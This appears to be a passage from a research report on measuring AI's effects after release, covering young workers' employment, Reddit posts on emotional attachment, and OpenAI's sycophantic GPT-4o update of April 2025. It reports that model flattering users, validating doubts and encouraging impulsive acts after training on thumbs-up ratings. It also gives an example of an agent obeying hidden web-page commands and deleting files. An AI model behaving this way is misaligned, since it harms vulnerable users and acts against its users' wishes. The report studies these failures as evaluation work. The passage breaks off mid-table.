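The most direct evidence of a mechanism comes from Anthropic's data on how people use its chatbot Claude. Anthropic classifies some conversations as automation, in which the user hands over a task, and others as augmentation, in which the user works on it with Claude. Young workers' employment fell by about ten percentage points more for each standard deviation increase in an occupation's share of automation. Augmentation had no such association. This pattern is consistent with AI replacing junior work, but the data describe Claude's users in general, who may not work at the firms in the sample.

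In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the revised paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates". They also see no sign of job losses across the economy. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed occupations.

The economists changed what their headline number measures between versions. The 2025 versions reported declines of 13% and then 16%, after adjusting for changes that affected each firm as a whole. The 19% figure is unadjusted, and the same measure stood at 15% in July 2025. The gap has therefore widened by four points in about a year, not six, as comparing the headline numbers would imply. The adjusted estimates still point to a decline, but they became more sensitive to the choice of method after the economists improved their data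 processing. This somewhat weakens the case that AI is the cause, because adjusting for firm-wide changes is one of the better ways to exclude other causes.

### Interest rates and the timing of the decline

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, attribute the fall in employment to higher interest rates. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI products. Using 238 million US job advertisements, they found that job advertisements in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began to raise rates and more than six months before ChatGPT appeared. Employment falls some time after firms stop hiring, as people leave and nobody replaces them.

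They also find it implausible that AI caused the decline so quickly. Almost half of the fall in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, but OpenAI didn't launch a version of ChatGPT for large companies until that August. Firms would have had to trust an unreliable new product, redesign their work around it and cut hiring within about half a year.

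A general hiring freeze can look as if it targets the young. Iscenko and Curto Millet imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, where employers hire and dismiss nobody for a year. The 22-year-olds turn 23 and no one takes their place, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter. Older groups keep their size because younger colleagues age into them. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) also names a low hiring rate as a major cause of young graduates' difficulties.

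This explains why a freeze hurts young workers most, but not why it would hurt them more in exposed occupations, unless the freeze was deeper there. Iscenko and Curto Millet point out that about 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations are in information, finance or professional services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth. They regard these industries as especially sensitive to interest rates.

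In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the occupations most exposed to AI are, on average, less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. Adjusting for rate sensitivity barely changes their estimate. But they accept that their measure of sensitivity may not capture how the 2022 rate increases affected office work, because it comes from the years before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries. A stronger reply is that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. They also find a similar gap among 18–21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree, where the ageing effect should differ less between exposed and unexposed occupations.

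After adjusting for firm-wide changes, they find that the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and they attribute the earlier fall at least partly to causes other than AI. They are therefore closer to their critics on 2023 than they appear to be in the public argument.

Government records lend some support to both sides. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, measured exposure to AI by industry and state rather than by occupation. Employment of 22–24-year-olds in the most exposed fifth fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's launch. Monetary policy may account for up to a quarter of the relative decline through mid-2025, which leaves most of it unexplained. Hiring fell immediately after the launch. That timing is consistent with an AI effect, but it also casts doubt on one, because so few firms could have started using a chatbot by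 then.

Newer job advertisements weaken one of the arguments for attributing the decline to interest rates. Iscenko and Curto Millet, whose data end in August 2025, found that junior and senior vacancies in exposed occupations had fallen roughly in parallel. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites figures from the job site Indeed showing that US entry-level advertisements fell by 7.5% in the year to May 2026, while senior ones rose by 14.7%. These figures cover all occupations, so they don't link the difference to AI, but the market no longer looks like a general hiring freeze.

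### A seven-month gap in Sweden

Sweden's central bank first raised rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's launch. Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues (2026), in *Same Storm, Different Boats*, used this gap to separate the two explanations. They fitted the following model to 4.6 million job advertisements:

ln(advertisements) = occupation + month + β₁·R·H + β₂·G·H + error

Here H is 1 for the most exposed quarter of occupations, R is 1 from the first rate rise onwards, and G is 1 from the month after ChatGPT's launch. β₁ measures how much more the exposed occupations declined after the rate rise, and β₂ measures any further decline after ChatGPT.

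The estimates were −0.127 for β₁ and −0.062 for β₂, or declines of about 12% and a further 6%. Only β₁ is statistically significant. Lodefalk and colleagues conclude that the fall in advertising mostly reflects tighter monetary policy, although β₁ would also include the effect of anything else that began in spring 2022. When they replaced the Swedish exposure index they had used with the score from the American study, more of the decline came after ChatGPT's release.

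A study using records of the whole Swedish workforce compared occupations more and less exposed to AI within the same employer in the same month. This removes the effects of shocks that hit a whole firm, such as more expensive loans. By the first half of 2025, employment of 22–25-year-olds had fallen by 5.5% in the most exposed occupations relative to the others. Employment of people over 50 had risen by 1.3%.

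So interest rates may explain why Swedish firms advertised fewer jobs, but not why they employed fewer young people in occupations exposed to AI. Exposed and unexposed occupations were already on different trends before ChatGPT, which weakens the employment result. However, the earlier trend for young workers was upward, so extending it would make the later fall look larger. Lodefalk and colleagues had no data on which Swedish employers used AI, and they report that Finnish researchers found no effect with the same kind of comparison.

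### Over-hiring, education and older trends

Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, which could have hurt junior programmers even without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that removing technology firms or computer occupations hardly changes their results. But the boom also reached other occupations exposed to AI. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2018–19 and mid-2020. This relative employment was back to its 2018–19 level by November 2022 and has since fallen about 17 points below it.

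They argue that a mere correction would have stopped at the old level. This is reasonable, but the decline was no faster after ChatGPT than before. Had it continued at its average pace from mid-2020 to November 2022, the further fall by June 2026 would have been about 19 points, slightly more than the actual one. Whether ChatGPT's arrival changed anything depends on whether the earlier decline would have ended by itself, and the payroll records can't show that.

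Education is the most serious rival explanation. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and recent graduates studied partly during the pandemic. The table compares how young workers' employment has changed since November 2022 in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, using firms with records going back to 2018. We calculated the intervals from the published standard errors.

| Adjusted for | Gap in percentage points | 95% interval |
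|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −25.0 to −10.8 |
| Interest-rate sensitivity | −17.8 | −25.8 to −9.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24.2 to −6.2 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9.1 | −19.5 to 1.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19.2 to 3.2 |

Adjusting for education halves the gap and makes it compatible with zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept this but question whether the adjustment is right. Language models are good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, so an occupation's share of graduates may partly measure its exposure to AI. In that case the adjustment removes some of AI's effect. But if graduates' prospects worsened for unrelated reasons, it removes a bias. These interpretations are hard to separate statistically because graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any of the least exposed occupations, which leaves no very suitable group to compare programmers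 with. Young workers in exposed occupations that employ few graduates have also lost ground, which suggests that education is not the whole explanation.

Researchers using online professional profiles and job advertisements found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce this finding with payroll records, where remote work makes less difference.

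The Stanford economists also concede that their numbers may not apply to the whole country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey whose estimate was compatible with zero. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services but diverge in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young workers' employment growing much faster in the most exposed occupations. Changes to the survey's weights explain part of the discrepancy. ADP's customers in the sample are also larger than the average firm, and some of the missing jobs may have moved to firms outside the sample.

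### What the Danish registers add

Measures of exposure are a poor guide to who uses AI. In *Beyond Exposure*, Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues (2026) found that exposure alone accounts for 14% of the differences in AI adoption between occupations. An index that also includes what workers and AI cost relative to what they produce accounts for almost 60%. An exposed occupation can therefore decline even if few employers in it have adopted AI.

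Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) measured chatbot adoption directly in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. In late 2024 they asked 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces whether they used chatbots and whether their employer encouraged it. The survey covered 11 occupations, including software developers, customer support specialists, office clerks and teachers. The researchers then linked the answers to official monthly records of earnings, hours and occupations through December 2024.

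Chatbot users whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9% more than comparable non-users whose employers didn't, but this difference predated ChatGPT. Humlum and Vestergaard used difference-in-differences and found no change in users' earnings or hours. They could rule out average effects larger than 2%. The result was the same for daily users and for those who said they saved more than an hour a day. Users moved into new occupations more often, and those who moved had faster earnings growth than other Danish workers.

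Early-career employment in exposed occupations, such as software development, customer support and marketing, also fell in Denmark. The share of early-career workers changed in the same way at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use and at those that did not, and the estimates rule out a difference of more than a third of a percentage point. If chatbots were replacing these workers, the fall should have been larger at the workplaces that encouraged chatbots.

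That bound is less tight than it sounds. Early-career workers made up about 8% of employment in these occupations, and their share had dropped by about 0.6 points. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, so the largest contribution compatible with the data is

0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 points

or nearly a quarter of the decline. Humlum and Vestergaard call this a small fraction. It also assumes that AI had no effect at the remaining workplaces, where it was in fact quite common. Even where employers offered no encouragement, tools or training, 41% of workers had used a chatbot at work, compared with 93% where employers offered all three. The study therefore mostly compares more AI with less AI.

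### Why the two studies can both be right

The American and Danish studies both find that early-career employment has fallen in occupations exposed to AI, but they reach different conclusions about whether AI adoption explains the decline. The Danish evidence counts against the simplest explanation, that firms hire fewer junior workers after they adopt chatbots. AI could still have contributed in ways that a comparison of workplaces would miss.

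Firms may have stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to do the work later. Such a freeze could affect both adopters and non-adopters of chatbots, and Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that it would push their estimates towards zero. The freeze counts as an effect of AI if the comparison is with a world without AI, but not if it is with a firm that didn't buy a chatbot, since that firm would have stopped hiring too.

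Surveys of managers suggest that expectations about AI could plausibly have reduced hiring, though perhaps only modestly. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of firms used AI, but they reported little impact so far. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, from the same project, reported that about a fifth of firms expected AI to reduce their employment over the following three years, most of them by less than 5%. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) found that managers were less willing to use AI instead of hiring a junior employee when the tasks were complex. Managers' answers about the future do not show that any firm actually cancelled a vacancy.

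AI may also destroy jobs outside the firm that adopts it. Humlum and Vestergaard argue that adopters can hurt other firms' workers only if the adopters' own employment or earnings change, and that neither did. This argument works for a firm that expands and takes its rivals' customers, but not for one that stops buying work from outsiders, since its own payroll stays the same. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, tracked thousands of companies' spending from 2021 to 2025 and found that firms were replacing freelancers from online marketplaces with AI. A young designer who lost that work would never have appeared in the adopting firm's employment records.

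Movement between firms could also make the American decline look worse than it is. Several studies reviewed in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) found that people started 10% to 20% more companies in industries where AI is useful. A sample of established firms would leave out any juniors the new companies hired. But so far, payrolls at newly opened businesses have not grown more in exposed industries than in others, so these businesses probably haven't absorbed many of the missing workers.

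National differences are a weaker explanation for the disagreement. According to Humlum and Vestergaard, Danish firms can hire and dismiss people about as easily as American ones, and Danish workers took up chatbots at a similar rate. Sweden protects long-serving employees more strongly, which could by itself make young workers more likely to lose their jobs. Pandemic hiring and later interest rates also differed between countries, so employment totals could differ even if AI had the same effect everywhere.

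The Danish data end in December 2024, before agents that complete long tasks on their own were common, so they can't show the effects of those agents. But this can't fully explain why the two studies differ, because much of the American decline had also happened by then. In the payroll data, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths averaged 13.2 points in 2024 and reached about 20.5 by mid-2026. If chatbots were too weak to affect Danish hiring by 2024, most of the American gap needs another explanation too.

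There is still little evidence from the period since AI agents came into use. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) examined the US monthly labour force survey through August 2026. Unemployment among recent graduates aged 22 to 25 was no higher that summer than its usual seasonal pattern would suggest. It also hadn't risen significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees, even when the count included people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one.

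This makes a sudden collapse in the graduate job market unlikely. It doesn't contradict the payroll study, because a graduate who fails to become a programmer and takes a job in a shop still counts as employed. Since Fairlie and Wu compared 2026 with the four previous years, their baseline also partly includes any harm that AI had done by 2023 or 2024.

### Data that could settle the dispute

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that the ideal dataset would cover every worker in the country at frequent intervals, with ages and occupations. Such a dataset would show how large the decline is nationally and whether the missing jobs have moved to other firms. To identify the cause, researchers would also need to link the data to each employer's use of AI. They can't make that link with ADP's records because the company removes the firms' identities.

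Researchers often use substitutes for adoption data because AI use inside firms is hard to observe. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (Schubert, 2026), for instance, counts job advertisements that mention generative AI. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that such counts capture ordinary chatbot use, which seldom requires hiring a specialist. *Labor, Despite AI*, by Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, may offer a better source. They are linking US government surveys of firms' AI use to workers' tax records. Their early results, based on surveys from 2022 and 2023, show exposed workers gaining relative to others. When they presented these results, they had not yet linked the 2024 and 2025 surveys, which matter more for this dispute.

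With dates of adoption, the rival explanations would make different predictions:

| Explanation | Pattern that would support it |
|---|---|
| Firms replace junior workers with AI | Junior hiring falls after a firm adopts AI, mostly in the work it automates |
| Firms hold back because they expect AI to improve | Junior hiring falls where managers expect this, whether or not the firm uses AI |
| Higher interest rates | Firms that depend on borrowing cut junior hiring most, and it recovers as rates fall |
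| Correction of pandemic over-hiring | The firms that grew fastest in 2020 and 2021 cut most |
| Disrupted education | The same cohorts stay behind as they age, and later graduates do better |

Adoption dates alone would not be enough, since firms choose when to adopt. A company in financial trouble may buy AI and stop hiring, both because of that trouble. Evaluators would need several years of records from before adoption, and ideally data on firms whose access to a tool depended on something unrelated to their business, such as a supplier's staggered rollout. They would also need to count freelancers and outside contractors, and to follow graduates who never got a job in the occupation, since a survey of employees would miss them.

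The data on expectations are the most urgent to collect. Tax and payroll records will still exist in five years, but a manager asked in 2031 why the firm hired no graduates in 2026 may not remember, or may assume the reason was AI after hearing so much about it.

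## User reports and usage records

Economists who study young workers knew to look at employment, but nobody was publicly tracking how many people grew attached to ChatGPT before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, so evaluators had no baseline or comparison group. To find effects that nobody planned to measure, they have to use records that exist for other reasons. For chatbots, these are mainly users' written accounts of their experiences and the conversations that companies store.

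### Three years of posts about ChatGPT

*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts by 89,346 people on r/ChatGPT, a forum that opened on the discussion site Reddit the day after ChatGPT's launch. The posts date from December 2022 to November 2025. The researchers drew topics from the posts instead of choosing them in advance. As in the petition study, software turned each post into a list of numbers, and a small neural network called a sparse autoencoder found 128 patterns that recurred in these lists. A language model described each pattern in words, such as "using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy", and labelled the posts that matched. The researchers then removed generic, very rare and irrelevant topics, which left 86.

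For each topic, they calculated its share of each day's posts, smoothed this over 30 days, and fitted a line that could bend only on the dates of twelve major releases:

share(t) = β₀ + Σ γⱼ · max(0, t − τⱼ)

Here τⱼ is the date of release j. The term max(0, t − τⱼ) is zero until the release and grows by one each day after it, so γⱼ is the change in slope at that date. Without bends, the share stays flat at β₀. To make sure a bend didn't depend on a few unusual posts, the researchers repeated the analysis on 100 random resamples of the posts and kept only the bends that appeared in at least half of them.

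Posts about emotional attachment and posts about therapy both began to rise when GPT-4o was released on May 13, 2024. Attachment or companionship rose from 0.6% of posts in January 2023 to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% to 3.0% by November 2025. More than 2,000 users posted about each topic, but only 446 posted about both, so the two groups were mostly different people.

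These percentages are based on few posts. The sample contains an average of 125 posts a day, so 3.8% is about five. About half of each day's posts were by people posting there for the first time, so the percentages don't come from just a handful of enthusiasts. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated, and people in a severe crisis may not post at all.

A topic's share of posts is also a poor measure of how many people use ChatGPT for it. Posts about programming became less common over the three years, even though people kept using ChatGPT to program. Dai and colleagues suggest that users post about what seems new or stirs strong feelings, and that programming with ChatGPT had become routine. Therapy posts could have multiplied because more people used ChatGPT for therapy, or because existing users became more willing to discuss it.

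### Why a change in slope is not yet an effect

Dai and colleagues make no formal causal claim and describe their method as a simplified interrupted time series. Other developments at about the same time could also have changed the trend. For example, OpenAI had added a memory feature to ChatGPT in April 2024, and a chatbot that remembers its user may encourage attachment whichever model it runs on.

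The dates are less precise than they look, because the method lets the line bend only at a release. If posts about therapy had begun to rise in early June for an unrelated reason, the method would probably still have placed the bend at GPT-4o's release, because the next date on the list was July 30.

A topic's share of posts can also rise without any increase in the number of posts about it. If seven posts in 1,000 are about therapy and the number of other posts halves, therapy's share doubles to 1.4%. Dai and colleagues checked for this and found that the forum's total volume did not follow the trends they had identified. A control group would help more. A forum about a rival chatbot might serve as one, although its members would read the same news and many would use ChatGPT too.

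### Could anyone have noticed at the time?

The researchers also built a monitoring method, PuLSE, that uses only the posts available up to each date. Every day it tests whether a topic's frequency has risen more than 5% above its past level. Repeating an ordinary statistical test every day would eventually produce a false alarm, so PuLSE uses a sequential test, which limits the chance of ever raising one to a chosen maximum (here 10%), however long the monitoring lasts.

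The earliest alert for therapy came on October 29, 2024, five and a half months after GPT-4o's release and about six months before the model's flattery became a public scandal. But the researchers picked the therapy topic by hand, knowing what had happened later. Someone monitoring the forum in 2024 would have had to choose it from 64 topics, and gratitude towards ChatGPT would have set off an alert at about the same time. The method raised no alert for therapy when it used topics learned only from posts up to March 2023.

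The alert would have come after other signs. OpenAI had discussed emotional reliance in a document accompanying GPT-4o in August 2024, and the Washington Post published an article on AI therapy four days before the alert. PuLSE would have added a measured trend to what were mostly individual stories, but it would not have shown that the trend was harmful. Of the posts about therapy but not companionship, 20% told a personal story about ChatGPT's positive impact, compared with 1.8% of all posts.

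### The flattering update of April 2025

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that in March 2025 the company's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person had. OpenAI was then preparing an update to GPT-4o and tested several versions on some users. One version stood out because people preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily.

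OpenAI finished releasing this version on Friday, April 25. Users immediately complained that it praised everything. When one asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, staff had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. They changed its standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

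OpenAI traced the problem to a combination of changes in training. Developers train a model partly by rewarding it for good answers, and OpenAI had added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the company believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

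The company had checked the update in three ways before release:

- Its automated tests generally gave good results, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
- Its A/B tests suggested that the small number of users who tried the update liked it. The tests recorded ratings, preferences and patterns of use, all of which flattery can improve.
- Expert testers talked to the model, and some said that it felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the A/B tests.

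Evaluators can learn the most from the failure of the A/B tests. OpenAI had a comparison group but measured how pleased users were rather than whether they were better off, so a larger test with the same measures would only have made the company more confident in the wrong decision.

OpenAI and some of its employees differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up an internal channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI later promised to test for sycophancy, to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release even if A/B tests look good, and to announce even small updates.

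When OpenAI withdrew the April update, it restored the version from late March, which it described as more balanced but which was still flattering. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates, which included the March one, were too sycophantic. Comparing users' mental health during and after the April update would therefore mean comparing a very flattering model with a somewhat less flattering one. The comparison would also cover only a few days of exposure to the April update.

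The most serious known cases extend beyond those days. The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Many of the crises developed over weeks or months. A Californian teenager who died by suicide in April had begun discussing suicide with the chatbot in March. His parents sued OpenAI in August, and by November the company faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. As with the Vanderbilt patients, nobody knows how many of these crises would have happened without the chatbot.

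In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusions. In the week after the release, 1,332 posts on r/ChatGPT, 27% of the sample, complained about the new model, about losing GPT-4o or about missing conversations. Dai and colleagues found that at least 406 of these complaints involved emotional engagement. The complaints were a reaction to GPT-4o's removal, so they are better evidence of attachment to that model in particular than the bend in May 2024 is, though they don't show that the model harmed users.

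Some users said they had lost a friend. By October OpenAI was letting customers choose a friendlier personality. That month the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### What OpenAI could see and what it looked for

OpenAI had much better data than anyone reading Reddit. It had the conversations themselves, knew which version each account received, and could count its users. But according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, its investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, not yet for signs of self-harm or distress.

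OpenAI had early warning signs. In 2020, its researchers examined Replika, an app that used the company's technology to provide artificial friends, and some worried about how dependent its users became. Altman said in August 2025 that OpenAI had been closely tracking emotional uses of ChatGPT for "the past year or so". Both accounts could be true if the company tracked how people used the chatbot but not what happened to them.

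Outsiders noticed the flattery within hours because it appeared in answers to almost everyone and anyone could reproduce it, but they could not tell how many vulnerable people had received such answers, or for how long. OpenAI's records seem to support the longer trend in the posts. In May 2025 the company wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier, which makes it less likely that people had only become more willing to post about it.

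### Shares of messages, users and posts

Four months later, OpenAI published seemingly contrary evidence in *How people are using ChatGPT*, which summarizes a working paper by Chatterji and colleagues (2025). They used automated tools to classify 1.5 million conversations from consumer accounts and found that 1.9% of messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues, a share they called fairly small. Anthropic reported that 2.9% of conversations with Claude were emotional.

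Both companies counted uses rather than people. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reported that in October 2025 OpenAI also estimated how many users were affected. In any given week, 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and another 0.15% expressed suicidal intent. With 800 million weekly users, each share is about 1.2 million people.

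| Measure of emotional use | Share |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT messages on companionship or social and emotional issues | 1.9% |
| Claude conversations of an emotional nature | 2.9% |
| ChatGPT users with signs of heightened attachment in a given week | 0.15% |
| r/ChatGPT posts about attachment or companionship, April 2025 | 3.8% |
| Complaints on r/ChatGPT after GPT-5's release that involved emotional engagement | at least 30.5% |

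These figures don't contradict each other, because each has a different denominator. If 1,000 users send 20,000 messages in a week and 380 of the messages (1.9%) are emotional, those 380 could come from 380 people who each sent one or from four people who each sent 95. The second pattern is much more worrying, but the share of emotional messages is the same in both.

Surveys usually ask whether people have ever used a chatbot in a certain way, which gives much higher numbers. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's use of technology, found that about one in three teenagers use AI chatbots for social interaction and relationships, according to Gizmodo. ChatGPT was handling over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to the United Nations University, so even 1.9% would be almost 50 million messages a day.

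### What the randomised study tested

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Over four weeks, 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned them to different conditions, including text or voice mode. The assigned conditions had no significant effects on outcomes such as loneliness, but people who chose to use ChatGPT more tended to end up worse off.

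Everyone in the experiment used ChatGPT, so the experiment could not estimate the effect of having a chatbot. If text and voice had made people equally lonely, comparing them would have shown no difference. Participants chose how much to chat, so the finding about heavy users doesn't come from randomisation, and lonely people may simply chat more. 404 Media reports that a separate study surveyed more than 2,000 people every three months for a year and found that chatbot use predicted later emotional isolation about as strongly as isolation predicted later chatbot use. Both associations were small.

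In a newer experiment that did include people without a chatbot, researchers at the University of British Columbia randomly assigned 296 new students to text another student, chat with a supportive chatbot or write one sentence a day in a journal. After two weeks, only those who had texted another student were less lonely, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). The chatbot did no better than the journal. This is evidence against a benefit for the average student, but it doesn't rule out serious harm to a few.

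Neither experiment was large enough to study rare harms. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible psychosis or mania, so a random sample of 981 would contain fewer than one such person on average. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the OpenAI study also took place in autumn 2024, before the most flattering versions of GPT-4o existed.

A hypothetical example shows how the usage study, the forum posts and the experiment can all be right. Suppose the share of users who are attached to ChatGPT doubles from 0.5% to 1%. Posts about attachment might also double, since these users have the most to write about. If half of their messages are emotional and they write as often as everyone else, those messages are only 0.5% of the total. A trial of 981 random users would include about ten of them. Even if each lost ten points on a 100-point scale of wellbeing, the average would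 fall by only 0.1 points. OpenAI similarly warned that averages across the platform in its own research may hide the impact of emotional use, because that use is concentrated in a small group.

### Collecting reports systematically

Examples of AI flattery spread on social media because they were funny and nearly everyone could find one. A failure that affects a few people over several weeks is much harder to show in a screenshot. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a permanent system through which people can report bad experiences with a particular AI product. Its operator would combine the reports over time and look for patterns, having decided in advance which ones call for action.

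One proposed model for user reports about AI systems is the US system for reporting health problems after vaccination. A single report of heart inflammation proves little, since some people would have fallen ill without the vaccine. Officials therefore look for problems that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine, and investigate them. Doctors first noticed heart inflammation after Covid-19 vaccination in individual patients. Analysis of the reports later helped show that the risk was mainly to younger men.

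Collecting reports without combining them achieves less. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint it receives to the bank or other company concerned, which has to respond. Academics have found troubling patterns in these complaints, but Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no case in which patterns in them led to enforcement or new legislation.

Reports have the same denominator problem as posts. Leaving aside mistaken reports, the number of reports per user is

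r = h × p

where h is the share of users who suffer harm and p is the share of those who report it. If a newspaper article doubles p, reports double even though the product is no more dangerous. An evaluator can partly avoid this by comparing two versions of a chatbot that similar people used in the same month. If p is the same for both, it cancels out, and the ratio of the report rates equals the ratio of the harm rates. This requires knowing how many people used each version, which usually only the company does.

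Choosing who runs the system involves a similar trade-off. A company can check a report against its records and fix the product, but it can also ignore or hide the results. An outside organization can publish what it finds, but it depends on whatever people choose to send and often on temporary funding. Campaigners could flood either kind of system with false reports. People with delusions may not recognize that anything is wrong, so a system for chatbots would also have to accept reports from their families.

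### Donated and replayed conversations

Some users give researchers their chat histories. These contain the chatbot's exact words, which users may misremember in a post or complaint, and they cover the weeks before a crisis. Dai and colleagues cite Chowdhury and Garimella's study of donated conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, which also found that emotional engagement grew over time. This makes the trend less likely to be specific to Reddit. But donors choose whether to take part, so their conversations can't show how common a problem is among all users.

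Researchers can also use old conversations to test new models. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Participants got free access to ChatGPT models in return for letting researchers publish their conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five newer OpenAI models write a new final reply to each of about 100,000 WildChat conversations. Another model then checked the replies for 19 kinds of failure, including encouraging emotional reliance. Because Sheahan and Carroll work at OpenAI, they could compare the results with failure rates in the company's private data.

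Predicted and actual rates differed by a factor of three to four on average, and 95% of predictions were within a factor of about 11. A predicted rate of 0.01% could mean an actual rate anywhere from roughly 0.001% to 0.1%. This is accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones. Errors were far larger for failures connected with longer tasks that involve tools. WildChat is also poorly suited to studying delusions that build up slowly, because the user wrote at most two messages in about two thirds of the sampled conversations.

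OpenAI tests a new model before release by replaying recent user conversations and having the model respond. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, for GPT-5.4, this method correctly predicted whether a type of failure would become more or less common in 92% of cases where the rate changed substantially. Predictions from deliberately difficult prompts were right 54% of the time. Replaying conversations could have caught the flattery in the April 2025 update, but only if someone had told the grader to look for it.

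*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using a model to search users' responses for signs of failures that nobody has listed. This should work well when users notice a mistake and object to it. It is less promising for flattery, which many users gave a thumbs-up.

None of these methods shows what happened to the person afterwards. Linking conversations to hospital records could, but it would combine two of people's most private records. Companies already take precautions with conversations alone. OpenAI removes identifying information before replaying them and leaves out users who have not allowed this use of their data. Chatterji and colleagues classified messages without reading them, which protected users but means that outsiders have to trust the classification. Independent researchers could check such work if they had legal access to company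 data. Until then, people who donate their conversations could also agree to answer questions about their health every few months. Researchers would then have both kinds of information with consent, although only for volunteers.

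## Investigations of single incidents

Sometimes an evaluator has to explain one event, such as an AI agent deleting a company's files while working on its own, rather than study posts or usage records from many people. A single event has no control group, so investigators work backwards from the harm, asking which earlier circumstances made a difference.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, borrow their approach to investigating incidents from aviation and other fields where accident investigation is well established. They treat an incident as a chain of causes. For example, an agent might receive poor instructions from its developer, open a web page containing hidden commands, and mistake those commands for its user's wishes. Changing any one of these causes might have prevented the harm.

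### Working backwards from the harm

Investigators have to secure the evidence first, because much of it disappears quickly. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, rank evidence about AI systems by how long it lasts. The contents of a chip's memory may not outlast a single request. The full text the model received, including any documents software retrieved for it, is usually lost when the request ends unless someone logged it. The most durable evidence is the training data and the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Developers usually keep both private, so the people harmed often can't get the evidence that would best explain what happened.

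Even logs may not last long enough. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also agreed with some customers to store nothing unless the law required it. Ezell and colleagues recommend longer storage for risky uses, such as helping people make financial decisions. They describe three types of evidence that investigators need:

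| Evidence | Examples | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Prompts, retrieved text, the model's written reasoning, its actions | What the agent received and did, and in what order |
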